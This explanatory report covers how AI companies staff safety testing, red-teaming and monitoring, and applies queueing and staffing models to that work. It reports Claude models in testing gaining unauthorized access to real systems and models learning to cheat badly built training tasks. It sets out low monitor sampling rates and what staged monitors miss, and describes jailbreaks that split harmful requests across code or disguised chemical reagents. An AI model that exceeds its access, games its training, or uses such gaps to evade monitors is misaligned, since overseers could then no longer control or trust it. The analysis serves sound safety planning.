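# Allocating AI safety staff, testing and monitoring: permanent capacity or assignment to each release

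## What safety work must an AI company staff, and what can be permanent or assigned?

At a company that builds large AI models, AI safety work is the testing, safeguarding, monitoring and repair that staff do to keep those models from causing serious harm. It takes engineers, computing power and weeks of work that the company could otherwise use for its next model. Managers therefore have to decide how much permanent capacity to keep, meaning staff, compute or budget that stay available whether or not a release is under way. The alternative is per-release assignment, which commits staff, compute or testing time to one release and frees them when it is done.

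OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, publish a fair amount about safety tasks but very little about headcount or budgets. We can therefore say with some confidence what work has to be done on a model and when, but we can usually only guess how many people do it.

A release is the launch of a new or updated model to users outside the company. A deployment is the use of a model in a particular setting, whether by the public, a customer, a contractor or the company's own staff. A model can have several deployments before it is released. Each deployment has one or more surfaces, which are the routes by which people or software use the model, such as an app, an API (which lets other software call the model), a contractor platform or a test environment.

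### One model, from training to retirement

Safety work starts before a model is ready to release. During reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks, a badly built task can teach the model to cheat, so somebody has to check the tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company's teams were producing training environments faster than its review system could vet them, and that a person had to judge the environments the system flagged. In April Anthropic froze changes to the environments for roughly a month, flagged more than 10% of those in its production mix, and reinstated them only after they were repaired.

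Staff also monitor training runs. Monitoring is automated or human review of what a model and its users do while the model is in use, and OpenAI now begins it well before anyone outside the company uses the model. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as its Sol model. Before the summer of 2026, it had concentrated monitoring on the runs it considered riskiest.

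The company's own employees are often the next to use a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such internal deployment, in which a small group of staff used a model trained for long-running tasks. They saw kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from these failures, so the deployment added to the work of testing as well as monitoring.

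Testing before release has two main parts. Capability evaluation measures what a model can do, especially whether it could help someone with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Red-teaming means trying to make a model or its safeguards fail in order to find weaknesses. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's account of how it meets Californian and EU rules, staff first run a suite of scalable evaluations. Some of these can rule out a dangerous level of capability, but none can establish on its own that a model has reached one. For that, OpenAI also uses human red-teamers, expert consultations and resource-intensive outside evaluations. The resources needed to test a release are therefore hard to predict. If the scalable evaluations rule out dangerous capability, little more testing is needed, but otherwise the company needs scarce experts at short notice.

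Companies report the results in a system card, which they publish with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. For one model, Anthropic reported separate tests of how well it resisted hidden malicious instructions in coding, computer use and browser use. It also reported a live bug bounty (payment to outsiders who find flaws), reports from pilot users and automated monitoring of internal use.

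Engineers build the safeguards. They may train the model to refuse certain requests, limit access to vetted users, or add classifiers, smaller programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. In a plan from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) set out four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower and more thorough checks after the fact, and a rapid response to jailbreaks, the tricks users find to get around the other layers. Anthropic planned to update the classifiers regularly with findings from monitoring, red-teaming and bug bounties, so a safeguard built for a launch still needs engineers afterwards.

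Then someone decides whether to launch. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation to leadership.

Monitoring continues after a release and leads to two further jobs. Investigators work out who is misusing a model and how. The cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) run from December 2025 to August 2026 and involve Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so the work is not tied to a single release. Incident responders judge how severe an incident is, contain it, look for the cause and report to the authorities. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for makers of the most advanced models, must normally submit an initial report within two days of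 learning that a model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

A model update can prompt a smaller round of safety work, and some assessments happen on a fixed schedule regardless of releases. OpenAI may run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risks have changed. Every six months, it also decides whether to revise the formal report on its most capable models. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones.

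Under the European Commission's code, a company can stop monitoring a model once it withdraws the model from the market, but it must keep the model secure until it deletes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or lets anyone download them. Models weaker than one already free to download are exempt from the security duty. A company that releases models often and rarely deletes them will therefore need staff to secure a growing number of old models.

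### People, compute, calendar time and access

All of these jobs need people, money, computing power and access to information. Published policies assign responsibility for these resources without giving amounts. Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources". Signatories of the European Commission's code promise that their management will oversee all four resources and that these will be "appropriate" to the risk. Neither document contains a ratio or a minimum headcount.

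Qualified safety staff take a long time to find. The European Commission's code lists three indicative qualifications for evaluators: a PhD or equivalent experience, a published and recognised evaluation method, or three years' work in a directly relevant field. Compute is easier to reassign, but monitoring needs a lot of it. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model as it runs takes roughly 20% of the compute used to run it.

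A company cannot hold calendar time in reserve. Under the European Commission's code, at least 20 business days is a suitable period for most evaluations. After finishing a round of evaluations three days past its own three-month deadline, Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. OpenAI made time in summer 2026 by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while staff hardened the research environment and extended monitoring.

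Access to the model is the resource people most easily overlook. Evaluators often need a version with few or no safeguards, because otherwise they measure the safeguards rather than the model. Giving them such a version creates a new security risk. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for testing, gained unauthorized access to real computer systems from a misconfigured outside test environment. Anthropic later acknowledged that its spring security drive had missed evaluations, especially third-party ones. A company that builds testing capacity therefore needs monitoring capacity too.

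### Funding and assignment are separate choices

A company decides whether to pay for safety capacity in months when no launch is near, and separately whether to have that capacity work on one particular release at a given time. Any combination is possible, although discussions tend to treat permanent capacity and per-release assignment as a single choice.

| | Not tied to one release | Pointed at one release |
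|---|---|---|
| **Permanently funded** | On-call monitoring team | Standing red team that rotates between launches |
| **Temporary** | Engineers borrowed in a crisis | Outside testers hired for one launch |

An on-call team is the easiest kind of permanent capacity to recognise. When OpenAI's monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI has not published how it staffs this response, but it is hard to see how a company could meet a 30-minute limit with people recruited after the alert.

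A permanent red team also costs money all year, but all of its work at a given time may be for the next launch. The evidence that companies work this way is indirect. As models grow more capable, Anthropic plans to develop its internal red-teaming until it is better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its established bug bounty programs combined, which implies keeping people in the job between launches. OpenAI scaled up its testing of safeguards for Astra, then an unreleased model, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. That work was for one release, but OpenAI did not disclose how much of it existing staff did.

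Outside testers can be temporary in both senses. Signatories of the European Commission's code bring in independent evaluators before a model goes on the market, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one or an early search finds nobody qualified. The code gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days. With the 20 days for the evaluation itself, a company starting from nothing needs about eight working weeks, so someone has to plan ahead even for testers hired for one launch.

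Borrowed engineers are a form of surge capacity, which is people or compute moved temporarily from other work to meet a peak or a crisis. In spring 2026 Anthropic redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and rotated some researchers out of model training. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before going back. These engineers count as temporary safety capacity because their assignment to safety work was temporary, even though their jobs were permanent.

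Outside testers can work for a fixed period without being assigned to a release. For example, a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the original report. Whether safety staff sit in a central team or in product teams also doesn't determine whether their work is permanent or assigned, since a company can fund either team permanently and assign either to a release.

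### What makes each task grow

Different pressures drive each task. The assignments in the table are a judgement based on published material, because no company releases workload figures by task.

| Task | Main driver of load | What else adds to it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Number of releases, including updates | Signs that a model's risks have changed | Full assessment before market entry and lighter checks later (European Commission) |
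| Red-teaming | Number of releases and number of surfaces | New attack techniques | Separate tests for coding, computer use and browser use (Anthropic) |
| Building safeguards | Number of releases and number of surfaces | Activity of attackers | Planned classifier updates as new jailbreaks appear (Anthropic) |
| Monitoring | Volume of use, including internal use and training | Number of surfaces | Overhead of roughly 20% of the compute watched (OpenAI) |
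| Investigation | Activity of attackers | Volume of use | Nine months of misuse cases across several models (Anthropic) |
| Incident response | Activity of attackers and failures by models | Number of surfaces | Round-the-clock response capability (OpenAI) |

A company decides how many releases it makes and can foresee peaks in testing. It has less control over volume of use and almost none over attackers. Surfaces complicate planning because they multiply other loads. A team that tests each of four releases a year on three surfaces runs 12 rounds of testing a year. Adding a fourth surface raises that to 16, even if the launch schedule stays the same.

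### Coverage and response time

Coverage and response time show whether an arrangement works. Coverage is the share of surfaces, activity and risks that testing or monitoring reaches. Response time is the time from a harmful event to its detection, and from detection to containment.

Monitoring coverage can vary widely within one company. According to figures ai.rud.is drew from the Risk Report, one of Anthropic's monitors checked every extended-reasoning output from common agent tools. A more thorough monitor checked 25% of consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal API traffic involving tools, and about 0.02% of the rest. A second stage filtered the alerts, leaving about 50 cases a week for people to read.

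A monitor that samples few actions can still catch misbehaviour that goes on for long enough. If it samples each action independently with probability *p*, the chance that it samples at least one of *n* harmful actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, that chance is about 86% for 1,000 harmful actions and 18% for 100, but only 0.2% for a single destructive command. The monitor must also recognise a harmful action when it samples one.

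Monitoring coverage can also fall without anyone deciding to cut it. Suppose full monitoring takes 20% as much compute as the use it covers, and a company sets aside 20 units of compute to monitor 100 units of use. If use doubles and the monitoring budget doesn't change, half the use goes unmonitored unless engineers find a monitor that needs less compute. Average coverage can also hide a platform that lacks a particular protection entirely. For example, Anthropic's contractor platforms ran for eleven months without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

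Detecting an incident can take orders of magnitude longer than containing it. The earliest of the test-environment incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July dated from April. Prompted by a disclosure from OpenAI, Anthropic staff began reviewing transcripts on July 23 and stopped all cyber evaluations that same day. Detection therefore took about three months and containment less than a day. In another case, contractors obtained a key that gave them access to unreleased models for roughly two weeks. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic contained that incident 90 minutes after learning of it.

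Published targets mostly cover the second interval. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system surfacing a concern, and the European Commission's reporting deadlines start when a company learns of its model's involvement. Neither covers the time before anyone notices a problem, which accounted for nearly all of the delay in the test-environment incidents.

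## How much does shared permanent capacity save, and when is temporary capacity cheaper?

Safety work can also be late because everyone able to do it is already busy. Operations research, the mathematical study of how organisations use limited resources, has standard models of that delay and of how much permanent capacity is worth paying for. The AI examples in this section use invented numbers.

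### Separate teams and a shared queue

Suppose a company has four product lines. On average, each line sends a release for evaluation every 2.5 weeks, and a team takes 2 weeks to evaluate it. The intervals and evaluation times vary at random, and no release goes out until a team has finished evaluating it. If each line has its own team, that team is busy for 2 ÷ 2.5 = 80% of the time. Releases can still often wait, even though the team is idle for the other 20%, because some arrive close together and some take longer than average to evaluate.

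In fact the average wait is 8 weeks. The M/M/1 model covers a single server with random arrivals and exponentially distributed service times, a pattern of many short jobs and a few long ones. Releases arrive at a rate of λ = 1/2.5 = 0.4 a week, the team can finish μ = 1/2 = 0.5 a week, and its utilisation is ρ = λ/μ = 0.8. The mean wait before work begins is

*W* = ρ / (μ − λ) = 0.8 / (0.5 − 0.4) = 8 weeks.

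A release takes 10 weeks to get through, including the evaluation. The team cannot save idle hours from a quiet month for a busy one, and after several releases arrive close together, the backlog shrinks by only one release every 10 weeks.

Now let the same four teams share one queue, with each team taking the next release whichever line it comes from. Operations researchers call this pooling. Each team is still busy 80% of the time, but a release waits only if all four are busy at once. The Erlang C formula gives the probability of that. Releases now arrive at 1.6 a week, which is enough to keep *a* = 1.6/0.5 = 3.2 teams busy on average. With *c* = 4 teams, the calculation has three steps:

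- *X* = (*a*^4 / 4!) / (1 − ρ) = 4.369 / 0.2 = 21.85
- *S* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2 + *a*³/6 = 14.78
- Probability of waiting = *X* / (*S* + *X*) = 21.85 / 36.63 = 0.596

The mean wait is that probability divided by the teams' spare capacity, 0.596 / (4 × 0.5 − 1.6), or about 1.49 weeks. *The Pooling Principle* (Cattani and Schmidt, 2005) gives a simpler approximation that managers can work out on a calculator, which yields 1.54 weeks.

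So the company cuts the wait by more than 80% without hiring anyone. Separate teams would each have to work about 50% faster to match that wait. The company can't reduce its staff to three teams instead, because the releases need 3.2 teams on average and the queue would grow without limit.

If the company pools its teams in pairs, the wait falls from 8 weeks to about 3.6, which is two thirds of the improvement from pooling all four teams. Cattani and Schmidt conclude that training some staff to handle a couple of types of work may achieve almost as much as training everyone to handle everything. That matters for safety teams because one person is unlikely to be expert in both biological weapons and browser attacks.

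A company that controls its own launch calendar can get roughly the benefit of pooling in pairs, without retraining anyone, by spacing its releases evenly. In the same approximation, the wait is proportional to the average of two terms that measure how irregular the arrivals and the job lengths are. Spacing each line's releases exactly 2.5 weeks apart would halve that average and reduce the separate teams' wait to about 4 weeks.

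All these waits are long-run averages, and a queue this busy takes years to reach them. *Two-Stage Staffing with Random Arrival Rate* (Yang and Shen, 2026) shows that formulas based on long-run averages can be misleading over short periods. In one simulated hospital shift that began with no patients, one such formula put 94 nurses on the regular rota and called in about 21 more on average. A simulation-based search found that 38 regular nurses and one or two extra were enough, at less than half the total cost. The gap narrowed when the shift began with a backlog. A new evaluation team that starts with an empty queue will likewise seem to have more than enough capacity for a while.

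### When a shared queue makes things worse

The four product lines in the illustration send identical kinds of work. In *On Pooling in Queueing Networks*, Mandelbaum and Reiman (1998) studied work that differs and found that pooling can help or hurt, with no limit on how much it can hurt. Their model merges specialised servers into one flexible server with their combined speed. If the jobs and servers are all alike, merging divides the total time by the number of servers. In the illustration, if the four teams could work together on each evaluation without losing efficiency, they would finish it in 2.5 weeks instead of 10, including the wait.

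A shared queue causes problems when some jobs are rare and very long, because each one delays every job behind it. With specialised servers, it would delay only other jobs of its kind.

Suppose one team checks routine updates and another runs full evaluations of new models. On average, a routine update arrives every week and takes half a week to check, while a full evaluation arrives every 20 weeks and takes 10 weeks of work. Each team is busy half the time. Including waiting, a routine update takes 1 week to finish and a full evaluation takes 20, for an average of 1.9 weeks across all jobs. If the company merges the teams into one that works twice as fast and takes jobs in order of arrival, the time to finish falls to 7.6 weeks for a full evaluation but rises to 2.9 for a routine update. Because there are 20 updates for every full evaluation, the average rises to 3.1 weeks.

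Mandelbaum and Reiman also point out that pooling is always at least as good as separate teams if the merged team can interrupt long jobs to do short ones and sets suitable priorities. Interrupting work is easier with compute than with people, since an expert who puts down a half-finished investigation loses track of where they were. Merging only some of the servers can leave a system unable to keep up with work it used to handle. This can happen when jobs pass back and forth between two merged groups that both work in order of arrival, because each group can leave the other without work.

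Some field evidence also counts against pooling. *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* used patient records from one emergency department from 2007 to 2010 to compare a shared queue with separate queues for each physician. Under separate queues, patients' stays were 17% shorter and their waits 9% shorter. For an average patient of medium severity, that meant 39 minutes off the stay and four off the wait. Interviews and observation suggested that this was because physicians with their own patients felt responsible for them and worked harder to move them through. The evidence comes from one hospital, and the explanation is less certain than the measurements. Still, physicians apparently worked faster with separate queues, whereas the queueing formulas assume that people work at the same speed however managers organise the queue.

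The formulas also assume that every job joins the queue. Sunar, Tu and Ziya (2021) show that when customers can see the queue and decide whether to join it, pooling can reduce performance, and the loss can grow with the size of the system. This might apply to optional safety reviews, because a product team can see the backlog and decide not to request one, but it doesn't apply to mandatory evaluations.

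### When the launch date is fixed

If a company is short of testers and won't delay a launch, the release gets less testing than it needs. Suppose ten testers have two weeks before a launch that needs 30 person-weeks of work. They can supply 10 × 2 = 20 person-weeks, or two thirds of the work. If two such launches fall in the same two weeks, they need 60 person-weeks in total, and the same testers can cover only one third.

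Annual totals don't show this shortfall. If the company makes 12 such launches a year, it needs 360 person-weeks of testing, and its ten testers supply 520. That is 44% more than it needs over the year, but it still never tests any launch fully.

Pooling helps here only when launches don't overlap. If the company permanently assigned five testers to each of two product lines, each group could cover only a third of its line's launch, even when the other line had no launch under way. A shared team of ten could cover two thirds of a single launch, but at most a third of each if both lines launched at once.

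Giving testers more time helps as much as adding testers. The European Commission's code treats 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. In that time, ten testers could supply 40 person-weeks, which is enough for one launch and two thirds of what two would need. AI companies have reportedly shortened the testing window. With one week instead of two, ten testers could do only a third of the work needed for a single launch.

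These fractions measure work done, not risk found. Testers who start with the most dangerous capabilities may miss little of the risk when they run out of time. But if a serious flaw shows up only after long probing, testers who finish two thirds of the work could find much less than two thirds of the risk. The arithmetic also assumes that 15 people can do in two weeks what ten do in three, but some tests can't be split among more people to finish sooner.

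To cover one launch fully, the company needs five more testers for two weeks. It could employ them all year or bring them in for each launch. Over *n* launches that don't overlap, each temporary tester is paid for 2*n* weeks, while a permanent one is paid for 52. If temporary staff cost 1.5 times as much per week, permanent staff become cheaper at 18 launches a year. If temporary staff cost four times as much, permanent staff become cheaper at seven. Both figures assume that permanent testers do nothing useful between launches, which understates their value because they could be building better tests.

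### How much of the total to make permanent

The same comparison works when demand varies continuously. Suppose a company already has some permanent capacity and is considering one more unit. It pays the permanent cost *c*p for that unit in every period. In return, it avoids the temporary cost *c*t in each period when demand is high enough to need the unit. The extra unit is worth having as long as

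*c*t × (probability that demand exceeds current permanent capacity) > *c*p.

The company should therefore add permanent capacity until the probability that demand exceeds it falls to *c*p/*c*t. This is a form of the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must decide how many newspapers to buy before knowing how many people will want one.

In *Prediction-Driven Surge Planning with Application to Emergency Department Nurse Staffing*, Hu, Chan and Dong derived the rule for hospitals that schedule regular nurses weeks ahead and can call in more expensive ones a few hours before a shift. They proved that for large systems with very uncertain demand, the rule comes close to the cheapest possible plan, and that adjusting for the randomness of individual arrivals brings it closer. In their simulations of a New York emergency department, this approach could cut annual staffing costs by 10–16%.

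Suppose the need for AI safety testing is normally distributed, with a mean of 100 person-weeks a quarter and a standard deviation of 30. Costs are given as multiples of the cost of one permanent person-week.

If temporary staff cost 1.5 times as much as permanent staff, the company should set permanent capacity so that it needs some temporary staff in two quarters out of three (a probability of 1/1.5). On the bell curve, that level is 0.43 standard deviations below mean demand, so the company should hold 100 − 0.43 × 30, or about 87 person-weeks. If temporary staff cost four times as much, the company should need them in one quarter out of four. That level is 0.67 standard deviations above the mean, or about 120 person-weeks.

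Even when temporary capacity carries a premium of only 5%, it is worth keeping about 50 person-weeks of permanent capacity, because demand almost never falls below that. *A Framework for Optimal Recruitment of Temporary and Permanent Healthcare Workers* (Malaki, Izady and de Menezes, 2023) similarly proves that relying on temporary workers alone is never the best plan for a health service that must treat every patient, if permanent staff are cheaper.

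We can also use the rule to calculate how much pooling saves. The average of 100 and standard deviation of 30 could come from four independent product lines, each with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 15. Independent fluctuations partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is only twice that of one line. If each line kept its own permanent staff and hired its own temporary staff, the company would lose this benefit.

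| Illustration, per quarter | Temporary staff cost 1.5 times as much | Temporary staff cost 4 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent capacity, one shared pool | 87 | 120 |
| Average total cost, one shared pool | 116 | 138 |
| Permanent capacity, four separate pools | 74 | 140 |
| Average total cost, four separate pools | 133 | 176 |

Sharing permanent capacity saves about 12% of the cost when temporary staff are cheap and 22% when they are expensive. When temporary staff are cheap, the shared pool has more permanent capacity than the separate pools, because its steadier workload keeps permanent staff busier.

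Under this bell curve, a manager who can't tell which premium applies loses less by holding too much permanent capacity than too little. If managers hold 120 person-weeks because they expect temporary staff to cost four times as much as permanent staff, but the true figure is 1.5 times, their average cost is about 127 instead of 116. If they hold 87 because they expect 1.5 times, but the true figure is four, their average cost is about 165 instead of 138.

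Temporary staff save less when demand is steady. In one of Yang and Shen's experiments, with the same premium of 1.5, the option to call in extra nurses saved only about 0.5% over a well-chosen fixed rota. When demand was more variable and making patients wait cost more, the option saved 18.6%. Demand for AI testing peaks before launches, so it is probably closer to the variable case.

Evidence from a working hospital is encouraging but limited. Hu, Chan and colleagues reported in *Implementing a prediction driven framework for emergency department nurse staffing* that the method reduced staffing costs by $162.04 an hour without slowing the flow of patients. Waiting until shortly before the shift reduced the forecast's average error only from 13.4% to 12.1%. A company usually knows far more about a launch two weeks ahead than six months ahead, so it may gain more than the hospital did by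 delaying part of its staffing decision.

### Specialists, clustered launches and unpriced risks

In safety work, a temporary person-week often gets less done than a permanent one, because a newcomer has to learn the model, the tools and the threats. The rule assumes the two are equal, so the premium has to account for the difference. If temporary staff cost 1.5 times as much and get half as much done, the effective premium is 3, and the right amount of permanent capacity rises from 87 to about 113.

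The need for specialists also limits pooling. A company with 100 person-weeks of testing capacity may have only five from people who can judge biological risk, and spare cybersecurity experts can't fill that gap. The company therefore has to calculate capacity separately for each speciality that others can't cover. The smaller and more erratic the demand for a speciality, the more spare capacity it needs relative to that demand. Compute is much more interchangeable, so the case for sharing it is stronger.

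Employers may also be unable to hire permanent specialists at any planned salary. Malaki and colleagues note that 10% of permanent nursing vacancies in Britain's National Health Service went unfilled in 2020. In their model, the best number of posts to advertise does not depend on how likely each number of qualified applicants is, provided the range of possible outcomes stays the same.

Clustered launches do more to weaken the case for sharing. AI companies have a motive to answer a rival's launch with one of their own, and a single rival can hurry several product lines at once. Suppose the correlation between the four lines' demands is 0.5 instead of zero. The standard deviation of total demand rises from 30 to about 47. With a premium of 4, the company should hold 132 person-weeks instead of 120, and its average cost rises from 138 to 160. With a premium of 1.5, it should hold less than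 before, about 80, and rely on temporary staff for the bigger peaks. Sharing would save nothing if all four lines always peaked together.

Temporary staff will also be hardest to find during those peaks, because rivals want the same outside testers in the same weeks. The formula should therefore use the price during a rush, which may be well above the average for the year. A company can protect itself by paying people to stay available. Hu and colleagues describe an extension of their model in which nurses receive a small payment for being on call and the higher rate if they work. *Optimizing the use of contingent labor when demand is uncertain* also covers on-call workers with guaranteed minimum pay. An AI company could sign similar contracts with outside evaluators and pay them something all year, but much less than it would pay full-time staff.

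Demand may also change over time. *The Nonstationary Newsvendor with (and without) Predictions* (2023) points out that the classic model assumes a known pattern of demand, whereas demand for staff in shops, call centres and emergency rooms shifts a great deal. If average testing needs grew from 100 to 130 person-weeks while the company kept permanent capacity for only 87, it would need temporary staff in 92% of quarters instead of 67%, and would pay a premium for work that had become routine.

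The cost of leaving work undone is the hardest number to estimate. The two-price rule doesn't need it, because the rule assumes that the company always brings in enough temporary staff. Hu and colleagues show that this assumption is reasonable when a unit of undone work costs more than temporary staff, in which case a mix of permanent and temporary staff is best. If undone work costs less than temporary staff but more than permanent staff, the company should use only permanent staff and leave some work undone at the peaks. The cost of undone work then replaces the temporary price in the formula, as it also must when no qualified temporary staff exist.

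Nobody knows what a missed safety risk costs, but the amount of permanent capacity a company should hold is not very sensitive to that cost. In the illustration, if a missed person-week of testing costs ten times as much as a permanent one, the company should hold about 138 person-weeks. This rises to 170 at 100 times the cost and 193 at 1,000 times. The increases are small because the illustration assumes demand follows a bell curve, which makes extreme demand very rare. They would be larger if crises could double or triple the workload overnight.

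Managers who would rather not put a price on a shortage of capacity can start from a budget. *Budget allocation for permanent and contingent capacity under stochastic demand* treats the budget as fixed and minimises the shortage. Temporary staff are useful if the company can carry unspent money over from a quiet quarter to a busy one. If unspent money lapses, permanent staff are always the better choice, because they supply more work for the same money in every quarter.

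The formula can also be used in reverse to find the price that a company's staffing plan implies for missed work when the company refuses to set one. Suppose it staffs for average demand and hires no one temporarily, so demand exceeds its capacity half the time. That plan is the cheapest only if a missed person-week of safety testing costs exactly twice as much as a permanent person-week. Few safety managers would defend that figure if asked directly.

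## Why does a live model need permanent monitoring capacity?

Demand for testing rises before a launch and falls afterward, but a released model needs monitoring every day because people keep using it until the company withdraws it. Under the staffing rule in the previous section, permanent capacity is the cheapest way to meet demand that never goes away, even if temporary staff cost only slightly more. How much capacity a company needs depends on how the cost of monitoring grows with use and how fast someone has to act on an alert.

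### A cheap check on everything and a costly check on a little

Suppose users hold 50 million conversations a day with a model. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to judge a conversation and works six productive hours a day, reading all of them would take about 1.4 million reviewers. Companies therefore monitor in stages. An automated detector that uses little computing power checks every conversation and flags the suspicious ones, a larger model that uses more computing power examines those, and people judge the few that remain.

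The compute cost of the two automated stages, as a share of the compute that serves the model to users, is

overhead = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂.

Here *c*₁ is the compute used by the first stage, as a share of serving compute, *f* is the share of conversations it flags, and *c*₂ is the compute used to examine a flagged conversation, as a share of the compute used to serve it. If the first stage uses 1% of serving compute and flags 1% of conversations, and the second stage uses 30%, the overhead is 1% + (1% × 30%) = 1.3%. Running the second stage on every conversation would use 30%.

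In this illustration, the first stage flags 500,000 conversations a day. If 0.2% of those go to human reviewers, they have 1,000 cases a day, which take about 167 hours to review, or a day's work for 28 people. People also use the model at weekends, so the company needs about 39 reviewers working five-day weeks, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

| Illustration | Overhead, as a share of serving compute | Cases for people each day | Reviewers on duty |
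|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.3% | 1,000 | 28 |
| Traffic doubles | 1.3% of twice the compute | 2,000 | 56 |
| Flag rate doubles | 1.6% | 2,000 | 56 |
| Both double | 1.6% of twice the compute | 4,000 | 111 |

When traffic doubles, every cost doubles, but the company probably also earns more. Doubling the flag rate brings in no extra revenue. It adds only 0.3 percentage points to the compute overhead, but it doubles the number of reviewers needed unless the second stage filters out more of the extra flags. A manager who looked only at compute could therefore underestimate the cost of a more sensitive detector.

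The flag rate can jump overnight, for instance when a new jailbreak spreads online. The 28 reviewers can judge 1,008 cases a day, only eight more than arrive on average. If 1,500 cases arrive one day, the reviewers end the day with a backlog of 492 and need about two months to clear it. Four more reviewers would cut that to a little over three days.

The illustration sends one conversation in 50,000 to a person, which is close to the rate suggested by the little evidence available on real systems. In March 2026, OpenAI described an earlier system for monitoring its internal coding agents. LLMBase's *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment* reports that about 1,000 alerts needed human review. According to AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*, these came from tens of millions of agent trajectories, the records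 of what an agent did on a task. Both are secondhand summaries, and employees using coding agents may behave quite differently from the public.

Monitoring in stages can miss cases at each stage. If the first stage catches 90% of harmful conversations, the second recognises 90% of those, and reviewers correctly judge 90% of the ones that reach them, the company finds 73% of harmful conversations. Better reviewers can't recover the conversations that the first stage failed to flag, and the company can't tell how many there are if nobody looks at unflagged conversations.

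OpenAI deals with this by sending a random 5% of unflagged traffic to the second stage, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, an account of the company's current system. It does this because it is still assessing whether its first stage can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. In the illustration, such a sample would raise the overhead from 1.3% to about 2.8%. The sample would have only a 1 in 20 chance of including any given harmful conversation that the first stage missed. But if the second stage found 50 harmful conversations in a week's sample, the company could estimate that the first stage had missed about 1,000 that week.

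### What the compute costs in practice

Anthropic has published the clearest record of how these costs change. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced classifiers trained on examples that a model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. A prototype withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming, but it used a lot of compute and refused too many harmless requests. A cheaper version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and increased compute costs by 23.7%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

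Attackers then found ways round it. Some split a harmful request across innocent-looking pieces of code and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". The classifiers judged questions and answers separately, so neither looked harmful.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced a pair of classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question. Red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities about half as often, but the new classifier used 50% more compute. The researchers then reduced the compute by checking exchanges in stages.

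| Anthropic's classifier systems | Compute overhead, with the older pair as 100 | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-teaming attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.019 |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 0.009 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 |

The last three vulnerability rates are based on two, five and one discoveries respectively, so their ranking is uncertain. The fall in compute is much clearer, and the formula explains much of it. In the third system, the small classifier needed about a third as much compute as the larger one for the same traffic, and the larger one examined only roughly 10% of traffic. If running the larger classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the staged system takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, the same share that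 Cunningham and colleagues report.

The best way to save more computation was therefore to reduce the amount used by the first stage. The researchers replaced that stage with an activation probe, a simple calculation on the internal signals the model already produces as it writes. For one open model, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In a month-long trial, the probe sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the second stage. Since the first stage now uses almost no computation, the formula gives a total of 0.055, about an eighth of 0.43. The researchers also report a roughly eightfold reduction.

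Anthropic puts the compute overhead of the final system at roughly 1% when the system guards Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be higher for a smaller model, because the second-stage classifier uses about the same amount of compute whichever model it guards.

Wrongly blocked requests also fell. The first version refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries, and the latest refuses 0.05%. At 50 million conversations a day, those rates would mean 190,000 and 25,000 daily refusals. Checking even the lower number would take about 700 reviewers, so a company that blocks requests on this scale has to let the classifier decide alone.

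*AI safety at the frontier*, a review of research from January 2026, finds that Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use low-compute probes first and then a larger model. Google DeepMind's probes read only what users type and are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are harder to separate from legitimate work. Existing jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method Google DeepMind tried.

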